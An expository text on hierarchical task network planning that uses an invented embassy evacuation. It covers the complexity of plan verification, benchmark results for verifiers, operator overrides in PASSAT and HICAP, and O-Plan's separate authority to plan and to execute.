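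*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that offers such explanations while helping people connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. The assistant presents the plan one step at a time, and the user can ask why any step is there. In a user study, people received its support very well, particularly those without expertise. However, the assistant also made the plan, gave the instructions and repaired the plan when something went wrong, so their response is weak evidence for the explanations themselves. Liking the assistant also doesn't show that users could find a mistake in its plan, as an operator who approves plans must.

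### Deciding whether a flat plan fits the library

An explanation takes for granted that the planner built the plan correctly. Sometimes an operator cannot assume this, because the planner's code might have a bug or somebody might have changed the plan afterwards. Verification is an independent check. For a flat plan, the problem is to decide whether a sequence of primitive steps meets two requirements:

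1. People can carry out the steps in the given order, with each step's conditions true when its turn comes.
2. The task library contains methods that break the top task down into exactly these steps, in an order that the methods allow.

A computer can check the first requirement quickly by simulating the plan. Plans from planners without methods need only this simulation and a check that the final state meets the goal. The second requirement, the conformity test, can be much harder to check.

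Suppose somebody has deleted INSPECT, so the flat plan is now ASSIGN ESCORT, COLLECT, TRANSPORT. The simulation finds no problem. An escort force is available, the escort is ready for COLLECT, and the evacuees are together for TRANSPORT. To find the fault, the program has to consider the trees that the library allows. There are two for EVACUATE, and their primitive steps are:

- CALL IN, RECEIVE, INSPECT, TRANSPORT
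- ASSIGN ESCORT, COLLECT, INSPECT, TRANSPORT

Neither matches, so the plan does not conform. Checking two trees is easy, but a library with 20 independent choices between two methods allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, trees. A good algorithm does not list them all, though in the worst case there may be no efficient way to avoid the search.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that verifying an HTN plan is NP-complete. A computer given a derivation of the plan can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Verification is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time given suitable evidence. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

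The proof that verification is in NP depends on showing that every valid plan has a derivation short enough to serve as evidence. Methods can be empty or can replace one task with a single other task, so a derivation might go on for a long time without adding a step. The proof establishes that if a plan of n steps has a derivation, it has one with at most n(|C| + 1) rounds, where |C| is the number of compound tasks in the library.

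To show that verification is as hard as anything in NP, they turned a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a verification problem. Imagine a town with |V| junctions and |E| roads, where a guard at a junction can watch every road that meets it. Can k guards watch all the roads? The translation uses one primitive task per junction, and a flat plan in which each junction appears |E| times. The top task breaks down into three kinds of compound task:

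- a road task for each road, which uses one copy of the junction at either end
- |V| − k "no guard" tasks, each of which uses up all |E| copies of one junction
- (k − 1)|E| spare tasks, each of which uses one copy of any junction

For example, suppose three junctions in a line, A–B–C, are joined by two roads, and there is one guard. The flat plan is A, A, B, B, C, C. There are two "no guard" tasks and no spare tasks. If the "no guard" tasks use up the As and the Cs, the two road tasks can each use one B. This derivation works and shows that a guard at B can watch both roads.

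Adding a road between A and C gives three roads, so the flat plan has three copies of each junction. The "no guard" tasks use up two junctions, so all three road tasks have to use the third. One of the roads doesn't touch that junction, so there is no derivation, just as one guard cannot watch all three roads. A verifier that was fast for every library would therefore also give a fast method for placing guards in every town.

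The tasks in this proof have no conditions, effects or ordering, and the tree is only two levels deep, so all the difficulty comes from working out which step belongs to which task. This is a worst-case result, and many libraries are easier. If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence, as in the EVACUATE library, methods behave like the rules of a simple grammar, and a program can verify a plan in polynomial time.

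### The same check with the tree

When the tree comes with the plan, the verifier no longer has to search for one. It goes through the compound tasks and compares the subtasks under each with the subtasks in the stated method, then simulates the primitive steps as before. For the plan without INSPECT, the tree is:

```
EVACUATE              [standard evacuation]
├── GATHER            [escorted pick-up]
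│   ├── ASSIGN ESCORT
│   └── COLLECT
└── TRANSPORT
```

GATHER passes the check because escorted pick-up consists of ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT. EVACUATE fails because standard evacuation has three subtasks and only two are present. The program can report that INSPECT is missing from EVACUATE, which is more helpful than reporting that no tree fits the flat plan. An operator could do the same check by hand by comparing the tree with the library.

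*Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2022) confirms that verification takes only polynomial time when the decomposition steps are present. The organisers of the 2020 International Planning Competition therefore required hierarchical planners to return those steps with their plans.

However, the record has to show which step in the plan came from which task. Behnke and colleagues proved that listing only the methods applied still leaves an NP-complete matching problem. Suppose three teams each carry out an escorted pick-up, so the plan contains three ASSIGN ESCORT steps and three COLLECT steps. Listing "escorted pick-up" three times doesn't show which escort goes with which collection. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, a 2024 paper, notes that verification remains NP-hard even when only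 primitive tasks are left and their orderings form very simple patterns. A designer can avoid the problem by numbering every step and using the same numbers in the tree.

A faulty tree doesn't prove that the flat plan is faulty, because the planner may have recorded the wrong method for steps that fit another one. If the tree fails the check, anyone who wants to know whether the steps are valid still has to solve the harder problem of finding out whether another decomposition produces them.

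Sometimes no tree is available. Planners often transform a library before planning, and they have to undo those transformations to report a tree in the original terms. Höller and colleagues add that a program that shortens or improves a finished plan may be unable to output the decomposition steps. Programs that verify flat plans are still useful in these cases.

### How verification programs work

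There are three main techniques for verifying a hierarchical plan. One is parsing, which works from the steps upward, much as in analysing the grammar of a sentence. Given the steps ASSIGN ESCORT, COLLECT and TRANSPORT, a parser combines the first two into GATHER. It then rejects the plan because it finds no method that combines GATHER and TRANSPORT into EVACUATE.

Another technique turns the problem into a large logical formula of true-or-false statements, such as "this place in the tree contains GATHER". A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then looks for true-or-false values that make the whole formula true, which would describe a suitable tree. The verifier starts with short trees and allows taller ones until it finds a match or passes a limit beyond which no tree could produce the plan.

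The third technique, from Höller and colleagues, uses an ordinary hierarchical planner to verify the plan. It changes the planning problem so that the only executable sequence is the plan being checked. For the plan without INSPECT, ASSIGN ESCORT can happen only at position 1, COLLECT only at position 2 and TRANSPORT only at position 3. INSPECT isn't in the plan, so it gets a condition that can never be true. The planner then searches for a plan for EVACUATE, but every method for that task leads to INSPECT, so the planner reports that no plan exists. If it had found a plan, it would have returned a tree as evidence.

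Höller and colleagues compared verifiers on plans from the 2020 competition's problems, with a limit of ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per plan. The invalid plans came from early versions of the competing planners, before their developers had removed the bugs. These are the shares of plans on which each verifier reached an answer:

| Verifier | Fixed order, valid (10,961 plans) | Fixed order, invalid (1,406) | Partial order, valid (1,211) | Partial order, invalid (138) |
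|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to planning, with a search-based planner | 99.3% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| Translation to planning, with a SAT-based planner | 89.0% | 51.7% | 98.9% | 46.4% |
| Parsing | 83.6% | 92.5% | Not supported | Not supported |

For an operator, the columns for invalid plans matter most, since the check is meant to catch them. The SAT-based planner was best at confirming valid partially ordered plans but reached an answer on fewer than half of the invalid ones. To reject a plan, a verifier has to rule out every possible tree, and the developers of such planners had not optimised them for problems without a solution.

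In *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, Lin, Behnke and Bercher (2023) largely removed this weakness for partially ordered plans. Their verifier confirmed 1,206 of the 1,211 valid plans and rejected all 339 plans in an enlarged invalid set. They made the additional invalid plans by adding a step to a valid plan, deleting one or swapping two, so the set includes faults like the missing INSPECT. On the same 339 plans, translation to planning gave an answer for 300 with the search-based planner but only 64 with the SAT-based planner, and all 64 contained actions that did not exist in the planning problem.

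The way Lin and colleagues built the set also shows a limit of testing for conformity. They altered 300 valid plans and discarded those that were still valid. This added 201 plans to the set, so about a third of the altered plans must have passed. Many of these changes were probably harmless, such as swapping two steps that can happen in either order. But if any had been a mistake that mattered in practice, the verifier would have missed it.

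These programs usually begin by replacing general tasks with specific ones. For example, they expand COLLECT(team, place) into a separate task for each combination of team and place, and the result can be very large. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) proves that verification without this expansion is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask, and EXPTIME-complete if methods may be empty. An EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Putting subtasks in a fixed order no longer makes the problem easier in either case. These results strengthen the case for keeping the tree when the planner produces it.

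### When a method's precondition has to hold

A verifier also has to check the preconditions of methods, such as the safe routes that embassy assembly requires. Some older verifiers could not do this for partially ordered plans, so Höller and colleagues made a second set of test problems without method preconditions. In the fixed-order group, this change made 343 invalid plans valid, because those plans had followed methods whose preconditions did not hold.

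In a partially ordered plan, it can be unclear when a method's precondition has to hold. Lin and colleagues accept a method if its precondition is true at some point the ordering allows before the method's first step. Suppose a patrol keeps the road to the embassy safe, and another part of the plan withdraws the patrol. The library doesn't specify whether the withdrawal comes before or after the call to the evacuees. If the final sequence withdraws the patrol first, the verifier can still accept the embassy assembly method because the road was safe before the withdrawal. The evacuees would then travel on an unguarded road.

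A stricter rule would require the precondition to hold when the method's first step starts. *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) shows how to translate such a rule into standard partially ordered HTN planning, so existing planners could apply it. An operator who relies on a verifier should know which rule it uses, because the rule determines when a condition such as "the routes are safe" must hold in an approved plan.

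### Faults in the library itself

Explanation and verification both assume that the task library and the description of the current situation are correct, as does the correctness proof for HICAP's SiN algorithm. If the escorted pick-up method sends heavy vehicles over the weak bridge, the program will still give COLLECT as the reason for the escort, and a verifier will still confirm that the plan follows the method.

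Gaps in the library affect both planners and verifiers. The home-theatre assistant had no action for unplugging a cable. Bercher and colleagues acknowledge that it might therefore fail to find a new plan after some mistakes, even though the user could pull the cable out. A verifier with the invented library would reject a plan modelled on Operation Sharp Edge, which had several evacuation sites.

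Rejections like this can help the people who maintain the library. Lin and colleagues mention that researchers use failed verification to find flaws in planning models. If experts know that a plan is good and the verifier rejects it, the library probably lacks a method or has a condition that is too strict. The reverse test would be to check which plans that failed in past operations the verifier accepts. Both tests require knowing, independently of the library, whether the plan was good.

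## Changing the plan and overriding a method

Maintainers can correct a task library after an operation, but an operator who knows during planning that a bridge is too weak needs to change the plan immediately. PASSAT, SRI International's prototype for special-operations planning, gave users several ways to do that. It had a library of templates for standard operating procedures and previous cases (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002), which do the same job as methods in the evacuation example.

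PASSAT's templates were less binding than an automatic planner's methods. In *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues treated the templates as guidelines, so a user could add or drop tasks or override conditions. They wanted this freedom for fields such as special operations and disaster relief, which are too complex for anyone to write down all the relevant planning knowledge.

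### An agenda of decisions

O-Plan's agenda lists flaws for the planner to process, whereas PASSAT's lists decisions for the user: which tasks to expand, which values to choose, and what to do about conditions that PASSAT could not confirm.

When the user applies a template, PASSAT adds the template's subtasks and conditions to the plan, removes the parent task's entry from the agenda, and creates entries for whatever is still open. It removes conditions that hold from the agenda and flags those that fail, leaving them there.

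Suppose that the operator applies embassy assembly to GATHER although gunmen hold the road. In a planner like PASSAT, the method goes into the plan anyway, and the agenda might contain these entries:

- Choose a landing zone for TRANSPORT.
- Unmet condition for GATHER: the routes to the embassy must be safe.

A plan with hundreds of tasks would have a very long agenda. PASSAT's users could filter the agenda by type and status, and sort it by priority or age. Wolverton (2004), in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring*, warned that so many choices might still overwhelm people, and added two automatic rankings. One starts with the decisions that eliminate the most later decisions. The other follows the order users made decisions in during previous sessions. Neither ranking accounts for how much harm a mistake could do, so an unmet safety condition might end up well down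 the list.

### Ways to change the evacuation plan

If the gunmen leave, the operator can change the method for GATHER from escorted pick-up to embassy assembly. CALL IN and RECEIVE then replace ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT, and the rest of the plan stays the same. HICAP's users could also switch methods, and they could prepare contingency plans by trying several for the same task. But HICAP did not change the plan when a user revised an answer. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain that a new answer only changes the ranking of the cases, which may prompt the user to choose again. So if an operator reports that the gunmen have left, the escort stays in the plan until somebody removes it. This prevents unexpected changes, but a plan can then depend on an answer the operator has withdrawn.

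When no method is suitable, the operator has to write the subtasks. For an evacuation like Operation Sharp Edge, an operator could put GATHER AT NORTH SITE and GATHER AT SOUTH SITE under GATHER. Whenever a user expanded a task, PASSAT offered, alongside its templates, the option to write subtasks.

An operator might also drop INSPECT because the helicopters can wait only an hour. PASSAT let users drop a task instead of expanding it. HICAP allowed much larger cuts. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, its users could delete or replace any task together with everything beneath it, even when the tasks came from doctrine. For an operation as urgent as Eastern Exit, they could remove the whole branch for inserting a forward command element, or just as easily remove the search of evacuees.

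The operator can deal with the bridge by inserting a new task, CHECK BRIDGE, before COLLECT. If the library has no conditions or effects for this task, the planner can put it in the right place but cannot check whether it interferes with anything else, for example by keeping the escort busy.

Fixing a value means choosing a particular person, place or object for a step. When a PASSAT user has to choose a landing zone, the program lists the places that satisfy all the relevant conditions. The user can pick one, mark some as unacceptable, or enter a place that isn't on the list. For example, the embassy car park might be missing from the list because it is too small to meet the library's condition on size. A user who knows that a pilot has landed there before can enter it anyway, which overrides that condition. PASSAT then rechecks any other conditions that the choice affects.

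Finally, the operator can keep a method and tell the program to disregard an unmet condition. Myers and colleagues give three reasons why a user might want to do this. In the evacuation, each would call for a different follow-up:

| Reason for disregarding "the routes are safe" | Evacuation example | Sensible follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The user has more recent information | A patrol has just reported that the gunmen left | Update the situation report, so that other tasks use the new fact |
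| The condition is too strict for this situation | The gunmen are letting civilians through | Ask the library's maintainers to review the condition |
| The user wants to explore a what-if scenario | The operator wants to see how long embassy assembly would take | Restore the condition before anyone approves the plan |

### What an override costs

An override can produce a plan that the library cannot generate, as when the operator drops INSPECT or inserts CHECK BRIDGE. Conformity to the library is then no longer evidence for the changed part of the plan, and the correctness proof for HICAP's SiN algorithm no longer covers the result. The new plan may well be better than the old one, but somebody has to judge it on other grounds.

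The planner can still help with some of that judgement. If the operator drops ASSIGN ESCORT, the planner can report that nothing makes the escort ready for COLLECT. If the operator drops INSPECT, the planner can report only that the plan departs from standard evacuation, because no later step depends on INSPECT. The planner's other checks are therefore weakest for tasks included only because doctrine requires them.

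HICAP's developers wrote that its plans stay within doctrine or the commander's modifications of it. This is true but gives little assurance, since a commander who could delete any branch could replace the whole hierarchy. A reviewer needs to know which parts the commander changed.

A verifier that has only the flat plan can't identify those parts, since it rejects the plan with CHECK BRIDGE whether or not INSPECT is missing too. With the tree, a program could mark the operator's changes:

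```
EVACUATE              [standard evacuation]
├── GATHER            [escorted pick-up, changed by operator]
│   ├── ASSIGN ESCORT
│   ├── CHECK BRIDGE  [added by operator]
│   └── COLLECT
├── INSPECT
└── TRANSPORT
```

The reviewer can then concentrate on GATHER. They still have to look for effects elsewhere, since the bridge check might delay the helicopters, but the change no longer stops them from seeing whether the rest of the plan follows the library.

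The marks would be more useful with a reason beside them. Myers and colleagues present their three reasons as a user's possible motives but don't describe a way to record which one applied. Without that record, a later reader could mistake a leftover what-if for a patrol's report. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also don't mention recording a reason when a HICAP user deletes a task. HICAP keeps the user's answers to its questions, which partly explain the choice of a case, but a deletion doesn't involve any questions.

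Designers of the period recognised the need for such records. *Template Enhancement through Knowledge Acquisition*, a Knowledge Capture and Discovery project page from the Active Templates programme, includes decisions and rationale in the information that templates were meant to capture. For an override, it would probably be enough to record the condition or task concerned, the reason, the time, and the person responsible, since some people who can edit a plan may not be allowed to approve the edit.

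### Starting from a sketch

A PASSAT user could also begin with a sketch, an outline containing only the tasks the user cares about. These tasks may be incomplete and may come from different levels of the hierarchy. The idea dates from Myers's *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (1997), which describes a program that infers which goals the user might have in mind and then completes the plan.

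Suppose an operator's sketch contains only EVACUATE and COLLECT. In the invented library, COLLECT appears only in escorted pick-up, so the program can fill in ASSIGN ESCORT, INSPECT and TRANSPORT. In a larger library, several plans might fit the sketch. PASSAT would then offer the possible expansions, and the user would choose one. These expansions leave open whatever the sketch does not determine.

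Some sketches have no legal completion, meaning no plan the templates allow contains everything in the sketch. Earlier work on sketching assumed this would not happen. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, dropped that assumption and dealt with two types of problem. One is a condition that does not hold. A sketch with CALL IN has this problem while gunmen hold the road, because only embassy assembly includes CALL IN. The other is an extraneous action, one with no place in the plan. CHECK BRIDGE would be extraneous because no method in the invented library contains it.

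PASSAT identifies such problems and possible repairs, and the user decides what to do. This is better than only reporting failure. CADET, the army battle planner, also displayed infeasible plans. But PASSAT checks a sketch against its templates. If it classes CHECK BRIDGE as extraneous, the obvious repair is to delete the step, although the operator may have included it because of a danger the library doesn't cover. It would be better to keep the step and mark it as the operator's addition.

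### Advice to the planner

Users can also influence a plan without editing it, by giving the planner general instructions that Myers calls advice. For example, a user might tell PASSAT to use no more than three landing zones and to keep each one within a mile of the hostages. PASSAT monitors the plan as it develops, notifies the user of any step that would violate the advice, and adds an entry to the agenda. The user can drop the advice if necessary.

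Advice began as a way of directing fully automatic planners. Myers (1996), in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, gave it a formal language and an algorithm that is sound and complete, so every plan it produces satisfies the advice, and it can find such a plan if one exists. Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, describes two forms:

- Role advice concerns the people or objects that a plan uses. For the evacuation, it might be "use armoured vehicles as transport when gathering evacuees".
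- Method advice concerns how to do a task, for example "don't use a military escort when gathering evacuees".

The planner can follow method advice about escorts only if somebody has labelled the methods that involve one. Myers calls these labels features. Unlike a precondition, a feature can stop the planner from using a method only if a user gives advice about it. Myers argues that mistakes in features are less serious than mistakes in methods, because features don't affect which plans are legal. But if nobody has labelled escorted pick-up as travelling by road, the planner might choose it even when the operator has advised it to avoid roads.

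The planner can treat advice as strict or relaxable. If the advice is strict, the planner returns a plan only if it can satisfy all of it. In the invented library, advice against escorts would leave no way to gather people when there are gunmen on the road. A planner that can relax the advice could offer escorted pick-up and report the conflict. Either way, any plan it returns conforms to the library, because advice only selects among the plans that the library allows. Operators who prefer one of those plans to another can use advice instead of an override.

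The same labels can help an operator see their choices. Myers describes ranking methods by qualities such as cost or comfort, then steering the planner towards different parts of the range. One run might favour cheap travel and another comfortable travel. For an evacuation, the rankings could cover speed and exposure to attack, so the operator would see two clearly different plans before editing either.

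### How hard it is to satisfy a request

Instead of overriding the library, an operator can ask the planner for a changed plan that still conforms to it. In *Change the Plan*, Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016) proved how much computation such requests may need. Several of the requests they studied came from a list based on experience with planning software for Mars rovers.

Unlike PASSAT's designers, they argue that a changed plan must still follow the methods in the library. HTN problems usually specify tasks and have no separate goal state. If the methods were only suggestions, any sequence that people could carry out would count as a solution. In the evacuation, ASSIGN ESCORT on its own would then be an acceptable plan, even though nobody would reach safety.

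This is a good reason to stop a program from ignoring the methods on its own, but a weaker reason to stop an operator, who knows what the evacuation is for. A planner could reasonably look first for a plan that follows the methods, and treat any other plan as an override that a person has to authorise.

Behnke and colleagues obtained these results:

| Request | Difficulty in HTN planning |
|---|---|
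| Add, remove or replace one step and leave the others alone | NP-complete |
| Put one step before another and keep the same steps | NP-complete |
| Keep the plan but stop relying on one effect of a step | NP-complete |
| Put one step before another, with at most k changes to the plan | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Find any plan that contains two given steps in a given order | Semi-decidable |
| Find any plan that includes everything in a sketch | Semi-decidable |
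| Find any plan that avoids certain steps | Semi-decidable |

In planning without methods, a program can add, remove or replace a step in polynomial time, but in HTN planning it also has to solve the verification problem for the new plan.

The proof for adding a step turns plan verification into a request to change a plan. Suppose somebody wants to verify a plan X for the task EVACUATE. The proof adds a new top task with two methods to the library. One method produces the steps of X directly, so X is a valid plan for the new task. The other consists of EVACUATE and an extra step, a, that appears nowhere else. If a user asks to add a to X, only the second method can supply it, so the answer is yes exactly when EVACUATE can produce X. A program that could always answer such requests quickly could therefore verify any plan quickly.

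NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder still. No algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, and the time needed can grow exponentially. For the request with at most k changes, Behnke and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to k. They suggest that this difficulty might not be a problem in practice if k is small, perhaps ten or fewer, but leave a more detailed analysis to future work.

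If a problem is semi-decidable, a program can eventually find a suitable plan if one exists, but may search forever if none does. This can happen when a task can reappear among its own subtasks. For example, a method for GATHER might collect one group of people and then call for another GATHER. In a library without such loops, completing a sketch is NEXPTIME-complete, so a program can always reach an answer, though perhaps not in time to be useful. The invented library has no loops and only two trees, so any request is easy to answer.

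For interactive use, Behnke and colleagues recommend a mechanism that switches to a more manageable problem after a certain time. The display should also distinguish "no such plan exists" from "no plan found yet", because an operator who confuses the two might abandon a good idea or make an unnecessary override.

The way an operator makes a request can also make it easier for the program to check. If the operator replaces COLLECT with RECEIVE in the flat plan, the program has to determine whether any tree fits the new steps. If the operator instead chooses embassy assembly under GATHER, that choice identifies the tree to check.

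Answering a request to put one step before another is NP-complete only because HTN planning usually accepts a partially ordered plan if at least one of its possible sequences works. If every sequence had to work, a program could answer it in polynomial time. That stricter rule might suit an evacuation better, since separate teams may carry out unordered tasks in any sequence.

Some of these requests don't need a new planning program. To complete a sketch containing GATHER and CALL IN, a translator can make each one leave a marker in the plan and add an artificial final step that requires both markers. An ordinary HTN planner can then search for the plan. Behnke and colleagues describe similar translations for other requests, but in 2016 they knew of no HTN system that could handle the changes on their list.

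### Which changed plan to show

Even when the planner can satisfy a request, it may have several ways to do so. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) discusses a cook who rejects a cream sauce. The planner could suggest a béchamel, which keeps the plan much the same, or a sauce made with stock, which means a trip to the supermarket. If the cook chooses the stock sauce, the planner should suggest buying the stock, even though the cook didn't ask for that, because making it from scratch would delay the meal.

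Behnke and colleagues recommend keeping successive plans similar, because people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once. They also point out that the request "without the cream sauce" might apply only tonight or always. An operator's rejection of an escort could be just as ambiguous. If the planner wrongly treated it as a lasting preference, it would leave escorts out of later plans.

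An unfinished plan may also turn out to be impossible to complete, and planners cannot always detect this in time. Behnke and colleagues warn that showing such a plan could seriously damage the user's trust, but their paper sets out research problems and does not test how users react.

### What the Active Templates programme learned

DARPA, which also funded PASSAT, began the Active Templates programme in 1998. The programme focused on planning military missions and controlling their execution, particularly in special operations. *Planning with Templates* (Dyer, Cross and colleagues, 2005) describes templates as standard operating procedures with variables to fill in. A user might see a template as a form, with software that calculates consequences and tracks changes.

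Comirem is a tool for scheduling and allocating resources. Its developers observed human planners and concluded that people executing a plan cannot easily tolerate huge changes to it. The developers therefore preferred to make a series of small, local changes instead of recalculating the best plan. For example, if a helicopter breaks down during an evacuation, recalculating everything might save twenty minutes but give every team a new job. Replacing only that helicopter leaves most people's instructions unchanged.

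Dyer and colleagues report this from observation and give no figures, so it remains unclear how large a change people will accept. A series of local repairs can also leave a plan much worse than a new one. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) found in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* that three recent algorithms each define repair differently, which affects the problems they can solve and the repairs they can make. An organisation choosing one would need to know which parts of a plan the algorithm may alter during an operation.

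Comirem's developers found that users wanted more automation in some circumstances than in others. Users could plan by hand, set the main constraints, choose from suggested solutions or let the program decide. *Comirem* (Smith, Hildum and Crimm, 2005) describes web forms that worked rather like a spreadsheet, so users could edit the current plan directly.

Other projects in the programme let users change the templates themselves. Tracker let ordinary users build their own forms, with properties, constraints and formulas, and refine them as they discovered how their work was really done. The Temple project was developing tools to help users add constraints to a template.

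Dyer, who had managed the programme, and colleagues report that nearly every prototype went on to further development and that "some are operationally used". They name none of the tools in use and describe no operation. The four projects they discuss do different jobs:

| Tool | What it did | Applications reported |
|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Generated plans from methods | Extending an evacuation planner, evaluating terrorist threats, controlling drones |
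| Comirem | Helped users schedule and allocate resources, or did it for them | Military air shipping |
| Heracles II | Found information and updated the consequences of users' choices | Travel planning, combining map data |
| Tracker | Let users build and fill in forms | An automated clearance tool and several others |

The evacuation planner in the first row is presumably HICAP, which its developers were combining with SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor. *Inferencing in Support of Active Templates* (Nau, 2005) also lists HICAP among the accomplishments of one of the programme's projects. None of these descriptions shows that a unit carried out an operation using an automatically generated plan. The tools in operational use could all have been forms and editors that helped people write their own plans.

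PASSAT has no documented deployment either. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) named users' lack of control as a major obstacle to the adoption of planning software in their final report, *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*. PASSAT gave users a great deal of control, so either that was not enough or other obstacles remained. One was the work of writing the templates. SRI International (2023) still described codifying plans as time-consuming in slides on a later military planning tool.

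## Authority to plan, authority to execute and responsibility for tasks

An operator who can change any part of a plan still has to decide how detailed the planner may make it and when people may start carrying it out. For example, an ambassador might want a rough evacuation plan today and a detailed one tomorrow, and might want an escort ready before deciding whether to evacuate. The operator therefore needs to give the planner authority, meaning advance permission to plan to a certain level of detail or to execute a certain part of a plan.

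### Options, phases and levels

In 1993 Tate proposed a way to manage authority in O-Plan, which divided the work between a task assigner, a planner and an execution system. The task assigner, normally a person, chose what the planner should work on. Under the proposal, the task assigner would also give authority for particular options, phases and levels:

- An option is one candidate plan. Two options can cover the same task under different assumptions, such as whether the roads are open.
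- A phase is a named part of the task, such as GATHER.
- A level is a depth of detail.

The planner works on each phase down to the authorised level. It then pauses, leaving the open items on its agenda until it has authority to plan in more detail. Executing each phase requires separate authority.

This amounts to two settings for every option o and phase p. L(o, p) is the deepest level to which the planner may work, and E(o, p) is whether anyone may carry out the phase (yes or no). The operator can raise L without changing E, so asking for a detailed plan does not commit anyone to action.

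Tate took the model from American military practice, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorise a commander to plan and carry out a mission through a series of orders. The early levels of such a plan select the type of mission and identify threats and locations, and the later ones add the movements of each unit. A concept plan stops at an earlier level than a detailed operation plan. The mission's phases start with mobilising forces and then deploying them. In simplified form, the orders give this authority:

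| Order | Authority to plan | Authority to execute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Concept plan | None |
| Planning | Detailed plan | None |
| Alert | Detailed plan | Mobilisation only |
| Execute | Detailed plan | All phases |

A commander can receive a later order without all the earlier ones, so a sudden crisis does not have to pass through every stage.

The invented evacuation can go through the same stages. Let level 1 contain GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT, and let level 2 contain the steps under GATHER. Tate's design allows any part of the tree to serve as a phase, so the operator can authorise ASSIGN ESCORT on its own:

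| Comparable order | Planning level | Execution | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | None | The planner writes GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT, then stops. "GATHER has no method yet" stays on the agenda. |
| Planning | 2 | None | The planner chooses escorted pick-up and adds ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT. |
| Alert | 2 | ASSIGN ESCORT | The escort gets ready but does not set out. |
| Execute | 2 | All | The escort collects the evacuees, and the remaining steps follow. |

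An operator who authorised execution at the first stage would accept either way of gathering people. Waiting for level 2 lets the operator see which one the planner chose before anyone starts driving.

Authorising one phase at a time can create new dangers. If the operator authorises COLLECT but holds back TRANSPORT, the evacuees will wait together in a place the gunmen may find. O-Plan's causal links would show that TRANSPORT depends on COLLECT, but not that waiting between the two is dangerous. Tate also notes that military phases overlap in practice, so stopping at the end of one phase may interrupt another that has already begun.

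The execution system has a more detailed model of its surroundings than the planner, which does not need information about exactly which activities the execution system will use. Tate hoped that the execution system would eventually work out further details and deal with some failures itself. Authority to execute COLLECT would then cover choices the operator had not seen, such as whether to wait at a roadblock or drive around it.

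### Why planning might need permission

Tate points out that even the news that somebody has decided to make a plan can affect the situation, whether or not anyone acts on the plan. A government might counter a threat by preparing a plan and making it public. But if the gunmen in the example learn that the embassy is arranging an escort, they might block more roads.

Planning can be hard to keep secret because planners have to ask questions. *Eastern Exit* (Siegel, 1991), a Center for Naval Analyses study of the Mogadishu evacuation, describes how the rescue force sent the embassy a list of 42 questions. The ships and the embassy had no secure radio link, so the planners read out only the numbers of the ten most urgent questions. The embassy replied by written message.

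Withholding authority to plan can also leave forces too little time to check their information. The embassy cut its official American staff from 147 to 37 on 19 December 1990, but the ambassador did not ask for military help until 2 January. Siegel argues that a warning or planning order in mid-December would have given the forces in the region time to check their information about the embassy. Much of it was wrong. Their map dated from 1969, and their files gave the embassy's old location, a mistake they discovered only because a warrant officer on one of the ships had once served in Mogadishu. Even with the right coordinates, two helicopters spent 15 to 20 minutes searching for the compound over a city at war.

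An order that authorised only planning might have prevented some of this without committing anyone to an evacuation. This argument benefits from hindsight, but such an order might also help in many other evacuations, since checking a map takes little effort and rarely provokes anyone.

### How much of the scheme O-Plan had

In 1993 most of this had been designed but not implemented. In the working version of O-Plan, the task assigner used a simple menu to tell the planner and the execution system when they could proceed.

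The following year, Tate wrote in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* that the architecture put neither the user nor the system "in charge". A person helping to make a plan worked through the same kind of module as the program's own planning routines. The person could ask to step in, and the program could prompt the person for a decision.

Tate was describing two different human roles, so this does not contradict a scheme in which people give the planner permission. The task assigner, normally a human, decides what to plan and how far to go. Within those limits, the planner user and the program work as equals on the plan's contents. One person might fill both roles, but in a large organisation different people would probably hold them, and the person improving the plan might have no authority to start it.

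By 1995 O-Plan had a basic version of the authority settings. Drabble and Tate, in *O-Plan*, show a line from its menu:

```
Authority: plan(all=inf), execute(all=no)
```

This means that the planner may plan every phase to any depth, and that nobody may execute anything yet.

Drabble and Tate demonstrated a separate set of controls for the planner user in *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, using an evacuation of three cities on an imaginary island. The user could set the planner to prompt for a choice or to choose automatically in three kinds of decision: which method to apply, which vehicle or other object to use, and what to do when the current plan failed. In the demonstration, the user chose ground transport for one city and named the vehicle, then chose helicopters for another city but let the planner pick which one. The planner needed considerably fewer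 steps to find a plan with this help than without it.

In the demonstration script, the user makes the planner ask by clicking each setting until it reads "auto", and lets the planner choose a vehicle for itself by clicking until the setting reads "ask". The menu presumably showed what another click would do, but an operator could easily have misread it and given the planner the opposite of the authority they intended.

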